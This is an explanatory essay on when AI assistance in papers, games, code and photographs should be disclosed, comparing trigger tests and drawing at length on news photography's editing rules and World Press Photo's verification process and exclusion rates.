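# When should AI assistance be disclosed? Thresholds for work that people and AI make together

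## What a disclosure threshold is, and why widespread AI use makes one hard to set

A disclosure threshold is the point at which the maker of a work must tell its audience that AI had a part in it. Scientific journals, news organisations, game stores and the European Union have adopted disclosure rules since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they set the threshold at different points. Some of the work they cover is AI-assisted, meaning that a person made the content with AI help, and some is AI-generated, meaning that an AI produced the content. The rules also differ on where to draw the line between the two.

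In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz asked how much AI involvement should qualify a piece of media for a label, who should apply the label, and what people would conclude about everything without one. The everyday examples of AI involvement at the time were sentence completion in Gmail and iMessage, but all three questions are still open.

### What counts as disclosure

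*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) defines disclosure in research articles as any information about the use or contributions of AI that the article gives for transparency. The same idea applies to a caption, a credit line or a notice on a shop page. Disclosure is easy to confuse with a ban, a correction or a provenance record.

A ban forbids a use of AI, while a disclosure rule allows it if the maker says so. The journal *Science* has had both. It refused AI-generated images but accepted AI help with writing if authors declared it, according to Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. Lawmakers often turn to labels to avoid a ban, and Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, describes labelling in EU law as a compromise between free expression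 and protection against deception. Platforms seem to prefer removing content to labelling it. In their statements about "synthetic media" under the EU's Digital Services Act up to April 2026, Sekwenz found about 130 million removals and 1.4 million labels, though it is unclear from the filings whether platforms removed any item because it was synthetic.

A correction repairs an error after publication. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) treats it as a separate duty from disclosure. Scientists must correct a reference that the AI invented even if they disclosed every use of AI, and they may have to disclose their use of AI even if the paper has no errors.

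A provenance record is data attached to a file that states how someone made and edited it. Software usually reads it, and the audience may never see it. Watermarks, which hide a machine-readable signal in the content itself, record less. Germani and Spitale (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that a watermark encodes only which model the content came from, not whether it is true. The EU's AI Act treats marking and disclosure separately. Companies that provide AI systems must support machine-readable marking, while the people and organisations that use those systems professionally must tell the audience about certain kinds of content. Records still matter to disclosure because without one nobody can check what the maker declared.

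### Trigger, discloser and audience

A threshold has to settle what triggers disclosure, who must make it, and to whom.

Weaver and colleagues propose that researchers should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide what is substantive, researchers ask whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or to assess its reliability. Small uses can add up to a substantive one. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting generally don't require disclosure. Weaver and colleagues rejected a percentage threshold because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of a research result AI influenced.

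A disclosure threshold defined in words can also be hard to apply. Matsubara (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when AI revises or edits a manuscript but not when it checks grammar and spelling. A tool that rewrites a clumsy sentence to make it grammatical does both. Weaver and colleagues also note that AI language editing may count as routine in some disciplines but as substantive in philosophy, where the argument depends more on the wording.

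The person who must disclose AI use is usually the person closest to the work, such as a paper's author, a game's developer or a video's uploader. That person generally also decides whether the work meets the threshold for disclosure, even though they have a reason not to disclose.

A disclosure can have more than one audience. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, would have authors report every use of AI to a journal's editors, but report to readers only the uses likely to influence the scientific content. For AI help with wording, Hosseini and colleagues want nearly the reverse. They propose a voluntary checkbox that stays hidden from editors and reviewers until after publication, so that it cannot prejudice them against authors who write in a second language. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *From Prompt to Practice*, students need a plain statement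 of how far AI shaped their course, while an accrediting body may want documentation of the process and the checks.

Under any threshold, readers also have to interpret papers that carry no AI statement. Weaver and colleagues list four possible explanations: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, used it substantively without disclosing it, or never considered the matter. Many respondents to the first round of their consultation therefore wanted every article to carry a statement, including an explicit "none above the threshold" where that applied. This would remove the ambiguity for readers who trust the authors, but everyone would have one more form to fill in.

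### How common AI assistance has become

Disclosure thresholds are harder to set when AI use is widespread, and in research writing it is close to universal. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 77% of those from 2025 had AI help somewhere in the text, including 89% of those from December.

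Their method relies on words that became suddenly more frequent after ChatGPT appeared. Let β be the share of papers with AI help, h the share of human-written papers that contain a given word, and m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The share q of all papers with that word is then

q = (1 − β)h + βm, so that β = (q − h)/(m − h).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). For example, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these". In fact 50% did, so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Searching for many such words at once brings the minimum closer to the true value, because almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them.

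The estimate assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its old trend. But people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its habits, while others now avoid words that AI uses often, and Holzwarth and colleagues could not tell which effect is stronger. Their figure also counts papers in which AI edited only one paragraph. In random 255-word passages, the share was lower, at 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

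JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they reported that AI agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they had written about 27% themselves without AI. One in five said they had written no code without AI. The developers estimated these shares in broad bands, and the averages for the survey's three categories add up to 112%, so the figures give only a rough idea of the scale of the change.

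AI use is less common in writing at large. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated, after correcting for AI detectors' errors, that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That figure includes pages from before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is probably higher. The overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice the earlier pace.

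On these numbers, a rule that any AI use triggers disclosure would put the same disclosure statement on nearly nine in ten biomedical papers. It would also affect some countries more than others. In 2025 Holzwarth and colleagues found AI help in 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% from elsewhere.

Valve has already changed the disclosure rule on Steam, the largest test of a low threshold in the games trade. Since 2024 it has required developers to disclose generative AI on a game's store page. In January 2026 it reworded the form, and PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* connected the change to the spread of AI tools into nearly all professional software. Under the new wording, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, efficiency gains from such tools are "not the focus"; the form covers artwork, sound,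 narrative and other content that players consume. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, still objects. In remarks that Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it's 'really irresponsible' of Steam* collected, he called the notice a "Scarlet Letter" and predicted that AI would have a part in nearly all future games. Sweeney has an interest in the matter, since Epic competes with Valve and is building AI into its own game engine, but his prediction fits the JetBrains figures.

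Raising the threshold creates the opposite problem, because it exempts uses that some of the audience cares about. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites research from the same year in which social media users said they would prefer labels on all AI-generated content. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) tested more precisely which uses matter. They gave each of 727 Americans one imagined situation, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. People were more likely to say yes when the writer could not have produced a comparable text alone, let the AI take the lead, or used the AI's words with little editing. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text (to evaluate the writer, to teach or to entertain) made a measurable difference.

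Writers saw less need for disclosure than readers did. In the study's baseline situation, their odds of calling it necessary were about 80% lower. Nearly all of that gap came from cases where the writer let the AI lead, and the estimated difference almost disappeared when the writer had steered the AI towards a definite plan. So writers are least inclined to disclose in one of the situations where readers most want to know, and if writers apply a high threshold to themselves, some of the AI use that readers want to know about will go undisclosed. Participants were judging imagined texts, in August 2025, and could act differently with real ones.

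### What disclosure is for

Much of the disagreement about where the line belongs comes from people who want disclosure to do different jobs.

One job of disclosure is to prevent false beliefs. The need for it then depends on whether the AI's part is material, meaning likely to change what a reasonable member of the audience believes or does, and hardly at all on how much AI was used. The AI Act similarly defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A slightly altered video of a politician can qualify, even though a wholly generated cartoon might not.

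Another purpose of disclosure is to assign credit, so that people do not take credit for a machine's work. This puts the threshold wherever a contribution becomes large enough to deserve recognition, and that point changes over time. Hosseini and colleagues once favoured mandatory disclosure of AI writing help but no longer do, partly for this reason. They argue that nobody thanks a word processor, or the post office that carried a study's samples, however indispensable either was, and that AI that improves grammar and style is coming to be seen the same way. They limit the argument to revising text that a person has already written. Even there, the comparison with a post office is somewhat weak, because a model that revises a sentence can change its meaning, while a post office does not alter the samples.

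Disclosure can also let people act on preferences about how others make things. Some players will not buy a game with AI art, even if the art is good and deceives nobody. Disclosure for this purpose has a lower threshold, because it must cover whatever the audience cares about. In a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Steam requires AI game disclosures*, Sweeney accepts AI tags at art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and in marketplaces for licensed content, where buyers need to know about rights, but rejects them in game shops. The players he complains about evidently think their preferences count there too.

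Finally, disclosure can help readers judge reliability. Weaver and colleagues' question about what a peer needs to know fits this purpose, and it focuses on data, analysis and interpretation. Disclosure for this purpose also needs to be detailed. Hosseini and colleagues point out that readers can't use a general note that the authors used ChatGPT to identify which passages to treat with caution. A threshold for reliability might therefore produce fewer but longer disclosures than one for preferences.

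The purposes of disclosure can conflict over a single piece of work. An AI that cleans the data from a drug trial deserves little credit, and few people would object to its use as a matter of taste, but a reviewer would want to know about it. An AI-painted album cover raises no question about the reliability of the music, but some buyers would still want to know that AI made it.

### Three tests and seven cases

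Most proposals for a threshold come down to one of three tests, or a mixture of them.

- A process test sets the threshold by how people and AI made the work, whatever its effect on the audience.
- An outcome test sets it by whether the finished work would mislead its audience without the disclosure.
- A responsibility test sets it by whether a person reviewed the work and answers for it.

Research on labels already uses a version of the first distinction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI content in social media, summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues that separates labels describing how content was made from labels warning that it may mislead. Responsibility matters under the AI Act, which exempts public-interest text from its disclosure duty if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

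Seven short cases show how the tests apply. Five concern a written report, with the model contributing anything from commas to the central idea. The other two concern photographs, because news photography had written rules about acceptable edits before generative AI arrived. One of the photography cases involves no AI.

1. A tool corrects the grammar of a report that a person wrote.
2. A model translates a report that a person wrote.
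3. A model drafts a report from the writer's notes, and the writer rewrites the draft.
4. A model writes a report, and a person skims it before publication.
5. A model supplies the thesis of a report, and a person writes every word.
6. A news organisation runs a photograph through AI noise reduction, which removes the grain from pictures taken in poor light.
7. A news organisation publishes a genuine, unedited photograph with a false caption.

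## How news photography defined acceptable editing

The best-known rules on editing news photographs date from about 1990, when newsrooms were moving from chemical darkrooms to computers. Photographs had been faked long before then. *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014) describes darkroom fakes that put politicians' heads on other people's bodies and removed opponents who had fallen out of favour. That work took skilled technicians hours, and software cut it to a few clicks. The profession had no central authority to decide what was acceptable. *Ethics in Photojournalism* (Bersak, 2006) quotes a textbook's remark that it has "no Bible, no rabbinical college, no Pope". Each organisation wrote its own rules or relied on custom.

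### The first rules for digital editing

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, issued its policy in 1990 as it switched to digital processing. Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* reprints the text. AP staff could never change the content of a photograph, but they could use the printing methods that newspapers had long accepted: cropping, dodging (lightening part of a picture), burning (darkening part of it) and toning (changing brightness, contrast or colour without moving, adding or deleting anything). They could retouch only scratches and dust. Colour adjustments had to be minimal, and the caption had to state any abnormal colour or tonality. Staff took doubtful cases to a senior editor.

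AP's reason for the policy was that pictures must tell the truth, but AP judged edits by the method used. The policy permitted some methods and banned the rest, so a photographer could not defend a deletion by arguing that it misled nobody.

The National Press Photographers Association, the American professional body, approved a statement in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in 1995. According to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, the statement calls it wrong to alter a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public". The association applies this more strictly than the wording requires. Read literally, the rule depends on whether the public is deceived, so it would allow a harmless deletion. But one of the association's examples of unethical editing is a newspaper picture from which the photographer had removed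 a stray pair of legs in the background.

American newspapers took up both versions. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies*, a collection of 38 codes, shows that the Journal News in New York State copied AP's policy almost word for word. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution promised not to manipulate any photograph "for any reason". Newsday banned only changes that would mislead readers by misrepresenting the event. The New York Times said nobody could add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects, except by cropping the edges. World Press Photo, which runs an international photojournalism contest, now uses the same five verbs in the same order.

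In May 1994, two years after a conference at New York University on news photography in the computer age, a committee there suggested an icon closer to today's AI labels. Media organisations would use it to distinguish lens-based pictures from computer-generated ones, so that readers could be more confident about where a picture came from. The icon is not among the practices that Campbell recorded twenty years later, when news organisations relied on a ban for news pictures and the words "photo illustration" for the exceptions. Because the icon had only two settings, it would not have settled how to label a camera picture with one computer-made patch.

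### What photo editors agreed on in 2014

World Press Photo revised its contest rules in 2009 to allow only retouching that met "currently accepted standards in the industry". Nobody had researched whether such standards existed, so in June 2014 the organisation commissioned David Campbell to find out.

Campbell approached 95 people in the 19 countries with the most entrants in that year's contest. Forty-five people from 15 countries took part, by interview or email. They included directors of photography, senior photo editors, photo agency staff and digital forensics experts. Campbell also collected written codes of ethics and compared them with the answers.

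All the respondents rejected adding or removing content in news and documentary pictures, and all accepted limited cropping, dodging and burning, toning, and conversion to black and white. Despite this agreement, most organisations had no written code and relied on custom or on the convictions of their photo editors. Campbell's contacts outside North America supplied only two written policies. People without a code described the same rules as people with one.

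That uniformity is good evidence of a shared norm, at least among senior people at respected organisations, but weaker evidence of what photographers did. More than half of those Campbell approached did not take part, and those who did were describing their own standards to a contest that disqualifies entrants for breaking them.

Respondents accepted toning if it was "minor", "normal", "subtle" or "moderate" and rejected it if it was "excessive", but none of them could say where acceptable toning became excessive. They judged case by case and gave a lot of weight to how the photographer had seen the scene, which an editor who was not there can hardly check. Few codes named the software tools that photographers could use. The news agency Reuters listed them, but its list did not cover newer Photoshop tools such as Content-Aware Fill, which replaces a selected area with texture that matches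 its surroundings.

The photo-processing lab 10b had a more exact definition, under which manipulation begins only when someone moves, replaces or clones pixels (cloning means copying pixels from one part of a photograph over another). This definition is easy to apply, but it means that no amount of toning counts as manipulation. Campbell, by contrast, thought toning becomes manipulation when it hides details, because the content has then changed. The 2014 contest jury had disqualified several entries on that ground.

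### Which edits the audience hears about

Taken together, the codes sorted a photographer's choices by what the audience had to be told.

| What the photographer did | Status in news | What the audience is told |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, toned moderately, removed dust or scratches | Allowed | Nothing |
| Added, moved or removed people or objects | Forbidden, but allowed in a photo illustration | A label such as "photo illustration" |
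| Directed a portrait or a re-enactment | Allowed within limits | An explanation in the caption |

The photo edits that needed no mention resemble the spelling and formatting help that Weaver and colleagues would leave out of AI disclosures. In each case, the profession treats such changes as a routine part of production.

Labeling a picture a "photo illustration" took it out of the news category, but many editors did not think a label was enough to make a realistic fake acceptable. In the codes that Consumer Reports collected, Newsday required an illustration that distorted reality to be clearly labeled and so obvious or exaggerated that no reasonable reader would believe it. The Kansas City Star did not allow altered photographs to look real, and where feasible it wanted the caption to explain any special effects. The editors evidently expected some readers to look at the picture without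 reading the text.

Captions disclosed what the photographer did before taking the picture. World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest* forbids staging, which it defines as arranging something in order to mislead. It allows a deliberate re-enactment that serves a clear purpose if the photographer is open about it. It also allows posed portraits if the caption discloses any directions given to the subject and the subject is doing only what he or she would ordinarily do. The Sarasota Herald-Tribune's code gave the example that a caption should not say Joe Smith is working in his workshop if he is there only to have his picture taken.

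### Why a ban is hard to borrow

All these codes mainly banned certain edits rather than requiring photographers to disclose them. A news photographer could not clone out a lamp post, even if the caption admitted it, but could slightly lighten a face without telling readers. Readers therefore learned very little about how anyone had edited a news picture. They didn't need to know more as long as the publication followed its own rules, because an ordinary caption implied that nobody had added or removed anything.

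News photography is a limited precedent for AI disclosure. It shows that a profession can broadly agree on which edits change the content of a work, and can leave the others unmentioned without losing its standards. It gives much less evidence about allowing content-changing edits if the maker discloses them, because news organisations banned such edits instead. Few people want to forbid a model to translate a report or draft one from the writer's notes, so for these uses disclosure would have to serve the purpose that the ban served in photography.

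The caption rule for portraits and re-enactments is a closer match to AI disclosure, because it permits a practice as long as the photographer discloses it. Its threshold is very low. Entrants to the World Press Photo contest must disclose whether they influenced the scene "in any way". This can work in news photography because the codes otherwise forbid posing, so a note that the photographer directed the scene sets a picture apart from the rest. AI help is already too common in biomedical papers for a similar note to set a paper apart.

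The ban also depended on the kind of picture. Campbell's respondents generally treated sports and nature pictures like news, but they had no policies for fashion, where the prevailing attitude was that anything goes. Even the New York Times allowed its staff to set up or alter some portraits, still lifes and pictures of food or shoes without calling them photo illustrations. The exemption for fashion is defensible if nobody takes a fashion spread as evidence of what happened in front of the camera, but that defense assumes readers know how much retouching to expect. A reader may well know that magazines often retouch bodies and still misjudge what the person in an altered picture looks like.

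The same edit can therefore be allowed in one picture and forbidden in another, depending on what the audience takes the picture to be. Judging an edit this way is an outcome test, although the rules within news photography mostly concern process.

### Four disputed photographs

Four well-known cases show how the limits on editing worked in practice. Two disputes were about colour or brightness alone, one was about a small deletion, and the last was about toning that forensic examiners had cleared.

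In 1994 Time magazine ran a cover with a darkened police photograph of O.J. Simpson, a former American football star accused of murdering two people. Nobody had added or removed anything, so the cover was not manipulated under 10b's definition. But it would have broken AP's 1990 rule, which required colour adjustment to be minimal and captions to state any abnormal tonality. Campbell considers the cover more significant than cases in which photographers toned a picture for drama. A darker, more sinister face could affect what readers thought of a man awaiting trial.

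Changing the colours in a photograph can also invent a fact. Campbell cites a Swiss tabloid that in 1997 recoloured a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre, in Egypt, to look like a stream of blood. The edit moved no objects, so a rule that bans only moving or cloning pixels would allow it, although it is a worse deception than most deletions.

A 2006 picture by Patrick Schneider, a photographer at the Charlotte Observer, misled far less. He turned a brownish sky behind a silhouetted firefighter bright orange, and the paper dismissed him. The edit would have been arguable under the respondents' distinction between minor and excessive toning, but the Observer's own guidelines left almost no room for argument. According to Consumer Reports, they had stated since at least 2003 that photographers could not alter any colour from the original scene, including by excessive changes in saturation.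 The published picture would have given readers a wrong idea of the sky but apparently not of the fire, so there might have been little to punish if the paper had judged the edit by its effect on readers rather than by the process used.

The guidelines called for comparing a picture's colours with the original scene, which an editor could no longer see. The editor could compare the published picture only with the camera's file and the photographer's memory, which may differ.

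World Press Photo disqualified Stepan Rudik in 2010 for removing a tiny detail from a photograph. Rudik had also corrected the colour, straightened the frame and darkened its edges, and according to Campbell this processing made the image. The rules allowed all of these changes, although they affected the picture's look and mood far more than the deletion did.

Paul Hansen's World Press Photo of the Year for 2012 tested the same distinction in a dispute over toning. After a thorough forensic examination, analysts concluded that Hansen had not manipulated the picture. Critics still called it "overcooked" or complained that it was less objective than photojournalism should be. Campbell finds neither objection helpful, because every photograph is an interpretation and taste is not a measure of accuracy. He is right that "overcooked" is not a usable rule. But the critics had noticed that toning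 can make an event look grander or grimmer than it did to the people who were there, which the rule on deletions does not address.

World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* now gives more detail on toning. Entrants may not change hues so much that the colours diverge significantly from the originals, or change density, contrast, colour or saturation so that information in the picture disappears. The jury decides which changes are significant, helped by a video of examples based on past exclusions.

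The contest handles the two kinds of breach differently. If analysts find that an entrant has added, moved or removed something, the organisation itself excludes the entry. If they find heavy toning, they present it to the jury, which discusses the picture and decides. The contest gave named people the decision on toning and showed entrants some earlier results, but it never found an exact boundary.

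Schneider's orange sky would probably break the rule on hue. The Simpson cover is less certain, because the jury would have to decide whether the darkening hid information. The rule doesn't cover whether the darkening prejudiced viewers against Simpson.

### Why the darkroom is a poor guide

AP justified its list of permitted edits by comparing them to what people had long done in darkrooms. Many later codes relied on the same comparison, and editors were still using it in 2014. Campbell makes two objections to the comparison.

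The first objection is that a skilled printer could carry out almost any manipulation in a darkroom, and some respected photographers did. W. Eugene Smith, a celebrated magazine photographer, spliced negatives together to make some of his pictures. The phrase "darkroom techniques" therefore cannot separate honest edits from dishonest ones. This is a stronger objection to the phrase than to AP's rules, which named a few permitted methods and banned changes to content. AP could have written those rules without mentioning darkrooms.

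Campbell's second objection concerns how digital cameras work. A sensor measures only the intensity of light. To record colour, it has a mosaic of tiny filters over it, so that each point on the sensor measures red, green or blue. A finished colour picture needs all three values at every point, and software calculates the two missing ones from neighbouring measurements. In Campbell's illustration, the four neighbours of a point have the values 38, 42, 44 and 36, and the software gives the point their average:

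(38 + 42 + 44 + 36) / 4 = 40.

A camera with 24 million sensor points makes 24 million measurements, but the picture needs 72 million colour values. Software computes the other 48 million, or two-thirds of the total. The forensics researcher Hany Farid, whom Campbell cites, said that "two thirds of your pixels are fake".

If the photographer saves a RAW file, which holds the sensor's measurements, someone must later convert it and choose settings for white balance, contrast and noise. If the camera saves an ordinary JPEG, it applies these settings automatically, using its manufacturer's formulas, and usually discards part of the brightness range it recorded. Two cameras pointed at the same scene can therefore produce different pictures before anyone edits them. Campbell concludes that digital photography has no original image, only data that somebody has to process.

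If he is right, a rule against "processing" is meaningless, and so is the idea that a photograph straight from the camera is untouched. This is a serious problem for any process test that assumes a pure original. An AI disclosure rule that required a label for any computed pixel would apply to every digital photograph.

However, the argument does not show that all computed values are alike. Software that fills in a missing green value works from real measurements on every side, so it can go only slightly wrong, while a program that paints in a person has no measurement of that person. A RAW file is also a fixed record, even though it isn't yet a picture, so analysts can compare it with the published version to check whether a lamp post, for example, has been removed. World Press Photo still relies on the file as the camera recorded it, and Campbell himself advised photographers to keep an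 unmodified copy alongside the edited one.

Campbell preferred to ask what images do instead of what they are. In this view, a picture that serves as news should meet stricter criteria than one made as art, and those criteria should cover its whole production, from commission to caption, with each step documented. Captions need this attention because rules on editing do not cover them. Campbell describes how the BBC and social media users used Ami Vitale's photographs of women in Guinea-Bissau to illustrate a campaign for schoolgirls kidnapped in Nigeria. The deception did not require changing any pixels. One of the seven test cases, the genuine photograph with a false caption, presents the same problem.

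### The rules on AI tools

In November 2023, World Press Photo reversed a decision to allow AI-generated images in its Open Format category, which was meant for innovative techniques. Scores of photojournalists had signed an open letter in protest, and the reversal came within days, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash*. When it announced the reversal, the organisation also said which AI editing tools it would accept in ordinary photographs.

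The 2026 rules keep that approach. Every picture must come from a camera, and using generative fill, in which AI invents part of the image, automatically disqualifies an entry. Entrants may make limited use of AI noise reduction, automatic adjustment of colour and contrast, and tools that select an object for local adjustment. These tools must not significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information or remove information the camera captured. The organisation and the jury decide how much change is too much. The rules ban AI enlargement completely and name two products, Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, on the ground that they use generative models to add new information.

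Under these rules, a news organisation would not have to disclose AI noise reduction if the effect was modest. A better reason for treating enlargement differently than the share of values computed is that an AI enlarger draws on patterns from other pictures, and may add plausible detail that was never in front of the lens. An enlarger that doubles a picture's width and height must supply three-quarters of the pixels, but an ordinary camera already computes two-thirds of its colour values, so that share cannot be what matters. The distinction is still less clear than it looks, because AI noise reduction can also add detail when it replaces grain with its estimate of what lay underneath. The contest treats this risk as smaller for noise reduction, which is probably correct at low settings, and leaves the rest to the jury.

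The World Press Photo judging procedures also limit phone pictures to those taken in standard mode. This excludes portrait mode, creative lighting effects, panoramas and HDR, which merges several exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The procedures ban multiple exposures and stitched panoramas from any camera.

*Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, a photographer's essay on the 2026 rules, objects that they exclude much ordinary, honest photography. Landscape photographers routinely blend exposures, and a phone picture taken in portrait mode still comes from light that reached a sensor. The essay accepts the strict line for a contest in which pictures serve as evidence, but notes that such images are now the default outside photojournalism. It adds that every phone applies HDR automatically. If so, even entrants who try to follow the rule may find it hard,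 because a phone's standard mode may also combine several exposures.

The objection is strong against extending the contest's rules to photography in general. It is weaker against the contest itself, where exclusion is not an accusation of dishonesty and a single exposure is much easier to check against the camera's file. But the phone rule does show the drawback of a process test, because it excludes many pictures that mislead nobody in order to exclude a small number of misleading composites.

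Rules about tools also require photographers to know what their tools do. In November 2026 the New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the time being. The email warned that some functions used AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users". *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to the director of photography, Meaghan Looram, and a deputy, Josh Haner. Those functions could also cause a file's metadata to identify the photograph as AI-generated. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that, according to Adobe, its apps add such labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and users cannot turn them off. Photographers could therefore follow the Times's rules on content as they understood them and still deliver pictures with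 AI labels. The Times responded by banning a version of the software, a much blunter rule than its old list of forbidden changes.

AP has kept closer to its 1990 wording. *Standards around generative AI* (Barrett, August 2023) restates that AP does not alter any elements of its photographs, and therefore bars staff from using generative AI to add or subtract any. AP also refuses to transmit AI-generated images that it suspects are false depictions of reality, but it may use an AI-generated illustration that is the subject of a news story if the caption clearly labels it. AP has since revised its AI guidelines. The permitted uses reported in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) are research, translation, transcription, summaries and other work with words, and a journalist must review everything the AI produces.

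AP's photo rule depends on what happens to the picture, so it does not need a list of products that would go out of date with each new release. However, it leaves more to interpretation than a list would. Removing a person clearly subtracts an element, but it is unclear whether using AI to smooth away film-like grain in a night photograph does too.

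## How news photography enforced its rules

World Press Photo wrote its first rule on manipulation in 2009, but it could not reliably enforce it by looking at the entries alone. According to its *Why manipulation matters*, since 2014 it has required photographers in the late rounds of the contest to submit the original files their cameras recorded. Newspapers and agencies could impose harsher penalties, but in the best-known cases they did so only after somebody happened to notice an edit.

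### How the contest checks a photograph

The 2026 World Press Photo contest drew 57,376 images from 3,747 photographers, according to PetaPixel's *Over 70 Powerful Winners From the 2026 World Press Photo Contest* (2026). The contest compares only a small fraction with originals. Staff first check entries for simple breaches, such as stitched panoramas and wrong dates. Juries in six regions then each choose about 20 single pictures, 20 stories and 12 long-term projects, leaving roughly 300 entries.

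World Press Photo's *2026 Contest verification process* lists what these photographers must send. For a picture shot in RAW format, they send one file. For a JPEG, they send seven frames straight from the camera: the entry, the three frames before it and the three after it. The same applies to phone pictures, which must be emailed directly from the phone. Film photographers send unedited scans with a contact sheet. The contest probably asks for the extra frames because anyone can edit a JPEG and save it again, but faking six neighbouring frames to match would take far more work. The contest eliminates anyone who doesn't send the files. In 2016, 99% complied, according to World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016).

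Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* explains that they open both in Photoshop as separate layers, resize and align them, and switch back and forth. They also use blending modes, which combine the layers so that differences stand out. They compare the two histograms (charts of how many pixels have each brightness level) to find toning that hides something, and may lighten the original to see what was in its shadows. They work at full scale, with one image pixel per screen pixel, because a small edit can disappear when the picture is shrunk to fit the screen.

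Before 2018, the World Press Photo jury confirmed exclusions for cloning, and photographers had 36 hours to respond to the analysts' findings. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) announced that clear cases of cloning would lead to automatic exclusion "without recourse to the photographers". Since then, the organisers have excluded altered content themselves, and the jury has ruled only on doubtful toning. A second exclusion brings a five-year ban, which two photographers received in each year from 2017 to 2019.

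Comparing a picture with its RAW file can also clear a photographer. It cleared Paul Hansen after some critics suspected that his winning picture combined several photographs. Hansen said he had layered three versions of a single file, each processed differently. Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner* quotes Eduard de Kam, one of the experts who cleared him, who compared the RAW file with the winning version and found a fair amount of lightening and other processing.

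### What the checks found

The first results came out piecemeal. iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* cites an email in which the organisation said the jury had excluded 8% of late-round entries for 2014. For 2015, the organisation had requested files for 92 entries, and the jury had ruled out 20, or 22%. News reports usually gave this as 20%. The organisation's 2016 report also implies 20%, because it says 100 entries were analysed in 2015.

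From 2016 the organisation published technical reports. The table combines their figures with those in the email.

| Contest | Entries checked | Out for added or removed content | Out for toning | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 8% |
| 2015 | 92 | 12 | 8 | 22% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 | 17% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
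| 2019 | 440 requested | 32 photographers | 2 photographers | Not comparable |
| 2020 | 341 requested | 27 photographers | 6 photographers | Not comparable |
| 2024 | 141 (380 requested) | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2016 figure may be too low. That year's report also mentions four exclusions for changes in hue, and it is unclear whether the 22 toning cases include them. If they don't, the total was 33, or 19%, and the improvement on 2015 shrinks by nearly half.

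The 2024 exclusion rate depends even more on the denominator. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024) reports 38 exclusions, which is 27% of the entries that analysts reviewed but 10% of those for which the contest requested files. Two of the 29 toning exclusions were for heavy use of Denoise, an AI noise-reduction tool. The organisers concluded that Denoise adds new information to the picture when used at full strength. The contest therefore set its threshold for AI noise reduction, one of the seven test cases, by how strongly the photographer applied the tool.

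### Why the rates do not measure honesty

The table does not show whether photographers became more or less honest, partly because the organisers changed what they counted. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2019 Photo Contest* (2019) and *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) give the number of photographers excluded rather than entries excluded, and the number of files requested rather than files checked.

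The length of an entry matters as well, because one altered frame can sink a whole story. Suppose each frame has a 2% chance of breaking the rules, independently of the others. The chance that a story of n frames contains at least one breach is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 15% for eight frames and 18% for ten. World Press Photo cut the maximum length of a story from ten frames to eight for 2016 and went back to ten for 2017. The exclusion rate fell and then rose slightly, as this would predict. The real effect is probably smaller, since a photographer who over-edits one frame is likely to treat the rest of the story the same way.

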